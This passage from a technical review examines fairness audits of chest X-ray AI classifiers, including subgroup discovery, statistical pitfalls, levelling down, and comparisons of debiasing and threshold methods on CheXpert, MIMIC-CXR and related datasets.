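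The p value for the comparison of Black women with White men on enlarged cardiomediastinum was about 10⁻²⁰⁶, which is too small to be justified by 666 images. The test probably treated 1,000 redrawn samples as independent data. If so, drawing more samples would make the p value even smaller. The CheXpert test set is even less suited to this comparison than to one by race alone, because only about 18 of its images would show Black women if its demographic shares match those of the full dataset. The age comparison is more credible because it has roughly 100 images in each group.

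The comparison also favours the radiologists because other radiologists supplied the reference labels. If radiologists tend to overlook disease in one group, the three readers and the labels will share that mistake, and the readers' gap will look smaller than it is.

The MIMIC-CXR results come from far more images. Women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 had higher underdiagnosis rates, and the rate was higher still in some combinations, such as Black women. Among women, the FPR for No Finding differed by about 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Each of these two groups had more than 25,000 images, so chance can't explain a gap this large. Prevalence might explain much of it, since young women are more often healthy. The group sizes match those of the full collection, so the test probably included images that CheXzero was trained on.

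On the 480 MIMIC-CXR images, a new layer on the frozen model identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78 and Black women with an AUROC of 0.83. Three radiologists with more than ten years' experience identified race only slightly better than chance. As with other encoders, the new layer's results don't show that the model uses race to detect disease.

Gaps measured on small groups can be misleading, as one result from PadChest shows. The share of tracheostomy tubes the model missed differed by 100 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, so the model found every tube in one group and none in the other. Only 163 images had a tube, and about 14 of them came from the younger group if its share was the same as in the whole collection.

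These results also don't transfer directly to ordinary CheXpert classifiers. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with a DenseNet trained on disease labels. CheXzero had smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR, but the DenseNet generally had smaller gaps on the other four collections.

### Finding groups without labels

Subgroup discovery looks for groups of similar images, then checks how well the classifier works on each one. It needs no demographic data. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to CheXpert Plus, using a simplified version of the DOMINO method.

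1. Pass each validation image through an external encoder, and reduce its output to fewer numbers with principal component analysis.
2. Record the classifier's score for the image.
3. Fit a statistical model that sorts the images into 15 groups with similar features and similar scores.
4. Use the fitted model to assign the test images to these groups.
5. Measure the classifier's performance in each group of test images.

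The third step rates how well an image fits a group by multiplying three quantities:

probability of the group × probability of the features in the group × (probability of the score in the group)^γ

The method does not use the classifier's score when γ is 0, and larger values give the score more influence. Bissoto and colleagues found that raising γ exposed larger performance gaps but eventually made the groups less coherent. They chose 10 for CheXpert Plus.

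The encoder in the first step was CLIP, a general model trained on ordinary images and captions. Clustering the classifier's own features is also possible, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that these features may not show the differences in image quality that cause the classifier's errors, because training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation. An external encoder may preserve more of these differences.

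### What discovery added on CheXpert Plus

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, an October 2026 study by largely the same team, gives the fullest results. The researchers trained a cardiomegaly classifier on 178,684 images, and it had an AUROC of 0.85 on 22,281 test images. They found the 15 groups in another 22,263 images. The table compares some of the recorded groups with four of the discovered ones at a decision threshold of 0.5.

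| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 60 and over | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| White | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Asian | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Black | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| A5: high scores | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| A10: high scores, posteroanterior view, pacemakers | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| A9: women, high scores, support devices | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
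| A0: men with a high body mass index | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

The standard demographic table already showed that the classifier detected more enlarged hearts in Black patients than in White patients but also raised more false alarms, with almost the same AUROC. This pattern is typical of a shift in scores between groups. The AUROC was 0.05 lower in patients aged 60 and over.

Accuracy varied much more across the discovered groups, from 0.61 to 0.92, compared with 0.80 to 0.95 in the standard table. Sensitivity in 7 of the 15 groups differed significantly from that of all other images, as did specificity in 10.

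The most extreme group, A5, is weaker evidence than it looks because its main characteristic is that the classifier gave its images high scores. The classifier classified nearly all of them as positive at the threshold, so sensitivity had to be close to 1 and specificity close to 0. The accuracy of 0.61 is therefore just the share of those images that show cardiomegaly.

Even A5's low AUROC could arise without a hidden failure, because selecting images with high scores removes the easy comparisons between high and low scores. If scores are normally distributed with an overall AUROC of 0.85 and the threshold gives a specificity of 0.94, the AUROC among the images called positive is only 0.68, close to the observed 0.67. A5 could therefore appear in a classifier that works equally well for everyone. It was also the only group whose AUROC difference the researchers counted as significant.

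A10 is more informative because it points to a visible feature. Its AUROC of 0.87 is no lower than the overall value, so the classifier ranks these images well but calls too many of them positive. Pacemakers are one possible reason, since patients with them often have heart disease. A0 matters most for patients because the classifier missed nine in ten enlarged hearts in this group, even though its accuracy of 0.89 looked normal. But the 95% interval for sensitivity ran from about 0 to 0.20, which implies that the group had only a few dozen positive images.

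The demographic audit was still needed after group discovery. The discovered groups were more strongly associated with X-ray view and support devices than with sex or race. The only significant association with race or ethnicity was between Pacific Islanders and A10. The method could fail to place Black women in a separate group even if a classifier performed poorly for them.

The groups also depend on the encoder. When the researchers replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text, four groups were associated with lung disease and one with older patients, for whom sensitivity was 0.17. The group of high-scoring images appeared again with the same accuracy and AUROC as A5, as expected if selecting images by score produces this group.

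### Groups found by chance

Any search through enough groups will find one with poor results. Suppose a classifier is right on 85% of images, regardless of their content, and someone examines 100 random groups of 50 images. The standard error of each group's accuracy is 0.05, and the lowest of the 100 accuracies will typically be about 2.5 standard errors below the average, or about 0.72. A person looking at those 50 images may well think of a reason for the low accuracy, even though it arose by chance.

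Held-out validation measures accuracy for the group on images not used in the search. If chance produced the low value, accuracy on these images, assigned to the group by the same rule, will be about 0.85. If the weakness is real, accuracy will stay low. The October 2026 study fitted the groups on validation images and measured performance on test images. It also used a Bonferroni correction, because 15 groups still require many tests.

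Two further checks tested the method. In the first, the researchers added artificial hospital tags and bright vertical lines to CheXpert images, more often to those with cardiomegaly, and trained a classifier on them. Without labels for either mark, the method separated all four combinations of tag and line, so it can find strong, visible patterns, though real causes of error may be fainter. In the second, they retrained the classifier to do better on A10. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on 200 images with separate pacemaker annotations rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. With so few images, the rise could be due to chance.

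A held-out test does not remove every weakness. A5 would look just as bad on new images, because the rule would again select high scores. The study's tests for sensitivity and specificity also treat images as independent, and the study does not state that each patient's images stayed in one part of the data. If the same patients appear in both parts, a group built around a few unusual people can pass the held-out test.

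An auditor can avoid most of these problems by splitting the data by patient, testing by resampling patients, and repeating the search with several random starts and with γ at 0. For each group that remains, the auditor should compare the classifier's average score with the share of images that have the finding. If they match, the classifier is calibrated for that group, and the poor accuracy may only reflect uncertain cases. If they don't, a radiologist should look for a shared feature, such as a pacemaker, and label it in images from new patients. The auditor can then test the images with that feature like any other group.

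## Repeating the audit after trying to close a gap

A developer who learns of a gap can retrain the classifier or change its decision threshold. The auditor then repeats the audit and has to show both how large the gap is now and why it changed. A gap can close because the classifier improved for the worse-off group or because it got worse for the better-off one.

### Which group moved

Suppose the first audit found AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.84. The table shows three possible results of a correction.

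| | Better-off group | Worse-off group | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Both groups get worse | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Only the worse-off group improves | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Both groups improve | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.05 |

If both groups end up at 0.82, the gap is gone, but the classifier now puts 18% of pairs in the wrong order in each group, up from 12% in one and 16% in the other. Philosophers call this levelling down. A developer who looked only at the gap would rank this version first and the version that improves both groups last.

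Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, suggest that equality between groups matters less in diagnosis than when patients compete for a scarce resource, such as an intensive care bed. Using a classifier to sort a shared worklist is closer to competition for a scarce resource.

The auditor should run the old and new versions on the same test patients and compute the change in AUROC for each group. To get a confidence interval, the auditor resamples patients and recomputes the change in each sample. An image that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other, which cancels much of the sampling error in the change. If each version's AUROC has a standard error of 0.013 and the two errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the change is 0.008. The auditor can then apply a margin set in advance, such as allowing no group's AUROC to fall by more than 0.01.

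Retraining can itself change a gap by chance. When Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained the same encoder from three random starts, the largest and smallest race gaps in FPR differed by a median of 0.013, so a change of that size may be noise.

If the developer chose the correction because it did well on the auditor's test images, a second audit on those images will make it look better than it is. New patients avoid this problem, but a gap that looked large partly by luck will usually shrink on new patients even if the classifier hasn't changed. Running both the old and corrected versions on the new patients separates the effect of the correction from this shrinkage.

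### A published example

In *Improving Fairness of Automated Chest X-ray Diagnosis by Contrastive Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a DenseNet-121, pretrained on CheXpert, to produce similar features for images with the same diagnosis from different groups, and different features for images with different diagnoses from the same group. They tested it on 15,709 X-rays from a multi-hospital COVID-19 collection. The AUROC-like values for each race group follow.

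| | Ordinary network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.758 | 0.752 |
| Black | 0.878 | 0.839 |
| Other | 0.667 | 0.657 |
| Gap | 0.210 | 0.182 |

The gap narrowed, yet all three values fell. Lin and colleagues describe the effect on performance as a relative change of no more than 2%, but the value for Black patients fell by 4.4%. The drops for the other two groups could be chance, since Hanley and McNeil's formula gives standard errors of about 0.006 and 0.011. (The study's own confidence intervals are far narrower, apparently because they describe the average of 200 redrawn samples and not the spread.)

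This appears to be levelling down, but the measure used cannot confirm it. The measure is the chance that a COVID-19-positive image from one group scores higher than a negative image from any group. In the test data, 73% of Black patients' images and 35% of White patients' images were positive. A network that has learned this difference will give Black patients higher scores, which raises that group's value. Removing those higher scores lowers the value again, even if the network still separates Black patients with and without COVID-19 as well as before. Only the AUROC within each group would show whether the correction did harm.

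### Nine methods and simple balancing

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on chest X-rays alone, testing nine alternatives to ordinary training on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The simplest was data balancing, which shows the network images from smaller groups more often so that every group counts equally. Another trained a separate network for each group. Four methods were meant to enforce equalized odds, and three were meant to improve results for the worst-off patients, for instance by giving more weight during training to the group with the highest error.

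On the test set, no method did significantly better than balancing on any measure. Two of the methods aimed at the worst-off patients produced less accurate and worse calibrated classifiers. Balancing sometimes beat ordinary training, mainly in AUROC. Zhang and colleagues present the results for No Finding on MIMIC-CXR as representative of the other findings and of CheXpert.

On CheXpert, the comparison could still have missed a modest benefit for a small group. By the study's figures, the test set would contain about 2,000 images from Black patients, about 230 of them labeled No Finding, so an improvement of 0.01 in this group's AUROC could easily go unnoticed.

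The methods for equalized odds show how levelling down happens. Three of them add a penalty, weighted by λ, to the training objective when the scores of images with the same label differ between groups. At λ = 0, they are the same as data balancing. As Zhang and colleagues raised λ, no group improved overall, and any gain in sensitivity came with a loss of specificity. At high values, the gaps in sensitivity and FPR disappeared, but AUROC fell sharply and calibration got worse in every group.

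This happens because the penalty rewards the network for giving groups similar scores, and the easiest way to do that is to make all scores more alike. A network that gave every image a score of 0.3 would incur no penalty. The penalty does not reward the network for finding more disease in the worse-off group.

### When there is almost no gap to close

Zong and colleagues trained more than 7,000 models on ten medical imaging datasets to compare ordinary training with ten alternatives. On CheXpert they used a ResNet-18, a smaller network than DenseNet-121, to predict No Finding. With ordinary training, the AUROC gap was 0.0016 between White and non-White patients and 0.0002 between men and women.

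No method can usefully narrow gaps this small. The test set was a tenth of CheXpert, so it had roughly 1,250 No Finding images from White patients and 980 from everyone else. Even if the classifier worked equally well for both groups, chance would produce an average gap of about 0.008. The race gaps of all eleven methods were smaller than that, so ranking the methods by gap mostly ranks noise. (The White and non-White coding can also hide a gap that affects only Black patients.)

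The AUROCs themselves are more useful.

| Training method | Worse-off race group | Better-off race group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8784 | 0.8800 | 0.0016 |
| EnD | 0.8682 | 0.8683 | 0.0001 |
| GroupDRO | 0.8599 | 0.8664 | 0.0065 |
| SWAD | 0.8865 | 0.8886 | 0.0021 |

EnD tries to remove demographic information from the encoder's output. It had the smallest gap of any method, but both groups had lower AUROCs than with ordinary training. GroupDRO, which gives extra weight to the group with the highest error, lowered both AUROCs and widened the gap. SWAD averages the network's weights over many training steps and uses no demographic data. Its gap was slightly wider than that of ordinary training, but both groups had higher AUROCs. If a hospital has to choose, it should prefer SWAD here, although differences of less than 0.01 could be due to chance.

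SWAD had the best average rank for worst-group AUROC across the datasets, 2.8 out of 11, compared with 5.1 for ordinary training. However, no method, including SWAD, was statistically significantly better than ordinary training. This is only weak evidence that SWAD has no benefit, because the test used only the methods' ranks on a limited number of datasets.

Developers usually keep the version of a network with the best overall validation result. Keeping the version with the best worst-group AUROC instead takes little extra effort, and across the datasets it did significantly improve results for the worst-off group, without a significant loss overall. On CheXpert, it raised the AUROC of the worse-off race group only from 0.875 to 0.878.

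In this benchmark, only age has a large gap, at 0.10 with ordinary training. Resampling the age groups lowered the worst group's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.61, while SWAD raised it to 0.85. These figures are uncertain because patients under 20 account for only 0.8% of the images. A test set of this size would contain about 180 of their images, perhaps 40 of them labeled No Finding, so the standard error of the group's AUROC would be about 0.05.

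### Whether a correction holds at another hospital

Yang and colleagues (2024) had more success closing gaps. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR with six training methods. For cardiomegaly, the share of cases an ordinary network missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. GroupDRO and DANN, a method that trains the encoder to keep a second network from recognising the patient's group, could close this gap at a similar overall AUROC.

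This seems to contradict the results of Zhang and colleagues because the two studies used different fairness criteria. Equalized odds requires both error rates to match, whereas Yang and colleagues measured the gap in only one of them. A network can equalise the share of missed disease by shifting one group's scores, which leaves that group's AUROC unchanged and can raise its false alarm rate. For No Finding, the networks with smaller gaps did worse on other measures, with a lower average F1 and the larger calibration gaps described earlier.

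The corrections often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the networks on CheXpert and four other collections. For pleural effusion and age, networks with small gaps on MIMIC-CXR also had small gaps on the other collections, with a correlation of 0.98. For pneumothorax and combined groups of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so networks with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of finding and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had only a weak positive one. Overall AUROC, however, carried over consistently.

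A gap can appear when a network is used on data from another hospital. One network trained on CheXpert had almost the same FPR for No Finding in men and women at Stanford. On MIMIC-CXR, its FPR rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of about 3 points. The new gap equals the old gap plus the difference between these two changes, so reporting each group's change lets an auditor see where the problem arose.

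Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a network before testing it elsewhere. DANN had the smallest average gaps across 42 combinations of dataset, finding and attribute. The advantage may be real, but the reported p value of about 10⁻¹¹⁷ again seems to come from treating redrawn samples as independent data. Similar methods have done worse in other studies, including Lin and colleagues' study of COVID-19 data, where adversarial training widened the gaps by sex and race and narrowed only the gap by age.

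A small gap at the hospital that supplied the training data is therefore poor evidence of a small gap elsewhere. Every hospital that adopts the corrected classifier needs its own second audit, which should include the old version for comparison if it is still available.

### Newer training methods

In October 2026, Sun and colleagues reported the most relevant recent attempt to close a gap on CheXpert. Their network has one encoder with two branches, one for disease and one for age, sex and race. Training penalises any statistical dependence between the two branches and draws together images of patients from different groups who have the same diagnosis and similar disease patterns. Developers discard the demographic branch after training. The table gives averages over four findings for eight combinations of sex, age and race.

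| Method | Overall AUROC | AUROC gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.838 | 0.060 | 0.154 |
| Resampling | 0.831 | 0.058 | 0.143 |
| GroupDRO | 0.821 | 0.054 | 0.124 |
| DANN | 0.818 | 0.056 | 0.157 |
| New method | 0.834 | 0.050 | 0.109 |

The new method had the smallest gaps and lost the least AUROC. But the study doesn't report AUROC for each group, so its results can't rule out levelling down. The AUROC gap narrowed by about 0.009, which would happen if the best group's AUROC fell by 0.009 and the worst group's didn't change. Every alternative to ordinary training in the comparison had a lower overall AUROC, so the classifier probably got worse for at least some patients. The equalized odds gap fell more substantially, but the study reports no confidence intervals.

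The method also left much of the demographic information in the disease features. A small network could still predict sex from them with 82.5% accuracy, down from 86.2%.

Other researchers have changed what they build on top of a foundation model. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, from August 2026, kept the RAD-DINO encoder frozen and compared three ways of using its output on MIMIC-CXR. The simplest fed the output straight into the final layer, while the other two first passed it through an adapter, a small trainable network. The larger adapter, which combined features from several layers of the encoder, had the highest AUROC on all eight findings, raising it from 0.791 to 0.855 for pneumonia and from 0.908 to 0.944 for pleural effusion.

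The gaps between groups did not shrink consistently. The larger adapter reduced the race differences for lung lesions but tended to increase them for pneumonia. The study measured each group's distance from the overall AUROC, which rose by 0.064 for pneumonia with the adapter. A group would be worse off than without the adapter only if it fell further behind by more than that amount, so a wider gap could mean that every group improved, some more than others. The researchers were comparing adapters, not trying to correct unfairness, but their results suggest that a better classifier won't reliably close a gap by itself.

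Balancing the training data by race before building the classifier has not worked well either. Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained encoders on 5,576 MIMIC-CXR images from each of five racial and ethnic categories. The race gap in FPR within hospitals was still significant in 75 of 78 classifiers built on these encoders. Compared with classifiers whose encoders were pretrained on the usual mix, the gap was significantly wider in seven of 78 pairs and significantly narrower in eight. This was not a clean test of balancing, because the balanced set was less than a sixth of the size of the full training set and the final layer was still trained on the usual mix.

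The encoder's pretraining data made more difference. On the usual mix of patients, encoders pretrained on X-rays paired with reports had a higher overall AUROC than those pretrained on X-rays alone in all 52 comparisons, by a median of 0.043. The lowest AUROC among the race groups was significantly higher in 36 of them. Where the race gap in FPR changed significantly, pretraining with reports usually reduced it. This is the opposite of levelling down, because the worst-off group gained. However, the FPR gap within hospitals remained significant in 125 of 130 classifiers pretrained with reports.

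### Separate thresholds for each group

Lotfinia and colleagues advise developers to examine the decision threshold before retraining, because race groups in their data differed in error rates but not significantly in AUROC. They inferred this from the kind of gap they found and did not test any threshold method.

To set separate thresholds, the developer first decides which error rate to equalise. For a sensitivity of 0.80, the developer takes each group's validation images with the finding and sets that group's threshold so that 80% of them score at or above it. The network and its scores don't change, so each group's AUROC stays the same.

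This works best when one group's scores are simply higher than another's. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, raising the second group's threshold from 0.84 to 1.09 removes the differences in both error rates.

Some real gaps look like this. Lotfinia and colleagues found error rates for Hispanic and White patients under 40 on MIMIC-CXR that correspond to AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.78, if the scores are normally distributed. The classifiers would then distinguish sick from healthy patients about equally well in both groups, and using a different threshold for each group could remove nearly the whole gap. The calculation is rough because it uses medians over 117 classifiers.

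Changing thresholds cannot close a gap in AUROC. If scores are normally distributed and the two groups' AUROCs are 0.88 and 0.84, thresholds that give both groups an FPR of 0.20 result in sensitivities of 0.79 and 0.71. To equalise both error rates, the developer would have to level down again by making decisions worse in the better-off group, for example by overturning some of them at random, as Hardt and colleagues' method does when necessary.

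Even when thresholds can equalise the error rates, doing so can widen the gap in how often positive calls are correct. In Glocker and colleagues' CheXpert test set, giving Black patients the same error rates for pleural effusion as White patients would lead to more effusions being found, but the share of positive calls that are correct would fall from 68% to 64% for Black patients, compared with 72% for White patients.

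Zhang and colleagues raise a related objection, that a doctor's threshold should reflect how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm, and adjusting it to equalise errors breaks that link. If the effusion scores are calibrated and normally distributed, equal error rates would mean a positive call at an estimated risk of about 42% for White patients and 34% for Black patients. Zhang and colleagues lean towards using the most accurate classifier with one risk threshold for everybody. Their objection is strong when the scores are calibrated in each group. If the scores understate the risk for one group, applying the same threshold on true risk requires a lower score threshold for that group, so the objection then supports separate score thresholds.

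A separate threshold for a small group can be imprecise because the group may have few images with a given finding. Glocker and colleagues' validation set would contain about 900 images from Black patients, of which about 300 show an effusion. With the allowance for repeated images, if those 300 were used to set a threshold for a sensitivity of 0.80, the sensitivity achieved would have a margin of error of about 0.065. That is roughly the size of the gap the threshold is meant to close. Only about 22 of the 900 images would show a fracture, and the margin would be 0.24. For findings this rare, a separate threshold is more likely to create a gap than to remove one.

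The hospital also needs to know each patient's race. Yang and colleagues class 27.8% of CheXpert as "Other", meaning neither White, Black nor Asian, and these patients would need either their own threshold or the shared one. A patient's recorded race can also differ between admissions, so Lotfinia and colleagues assigned each MIMIC-CXR patient the race recorded most often. An error in recorded race slightly distorts an average in an audit, but it can change a patient's result when the hospital uses separate thresholds.

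Many people will object to using race this way even if the records are perfect. Two patients with the same score between the two thresholds would get different results because of their recorded race. The hospital would have to explain this to both of them, and equal group error rates would not be much of an explanation for the patient whose effusion it missed. Yang and colleagues think those who deploy the model should decide whether demographic variables should stand in for the causes of disease. Age and sex raise fewer problems, because hospitals record them more reliably and most of the groups are larger.

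A hospital that rejects separate thresholds by race can set them by radiograph view, as Lotter did, or lower the shared threshold. In the effusion example, a shared threshold low enough to raise sensitivity for Black patients from 0.71 to 0.77 would also raise it for White patients, from 0.77 to about 0.82. The gap in sensitivity would barely change, but the classifier would miss fewer effusions in both groups. The FPR would also rise, from 0.16 to 0.21 for Black patients and from 0.21 to about 0.27 for White patients. Radiologists would have about a thousand more false positives to check among the 17,692 images of White patients without an effusion.
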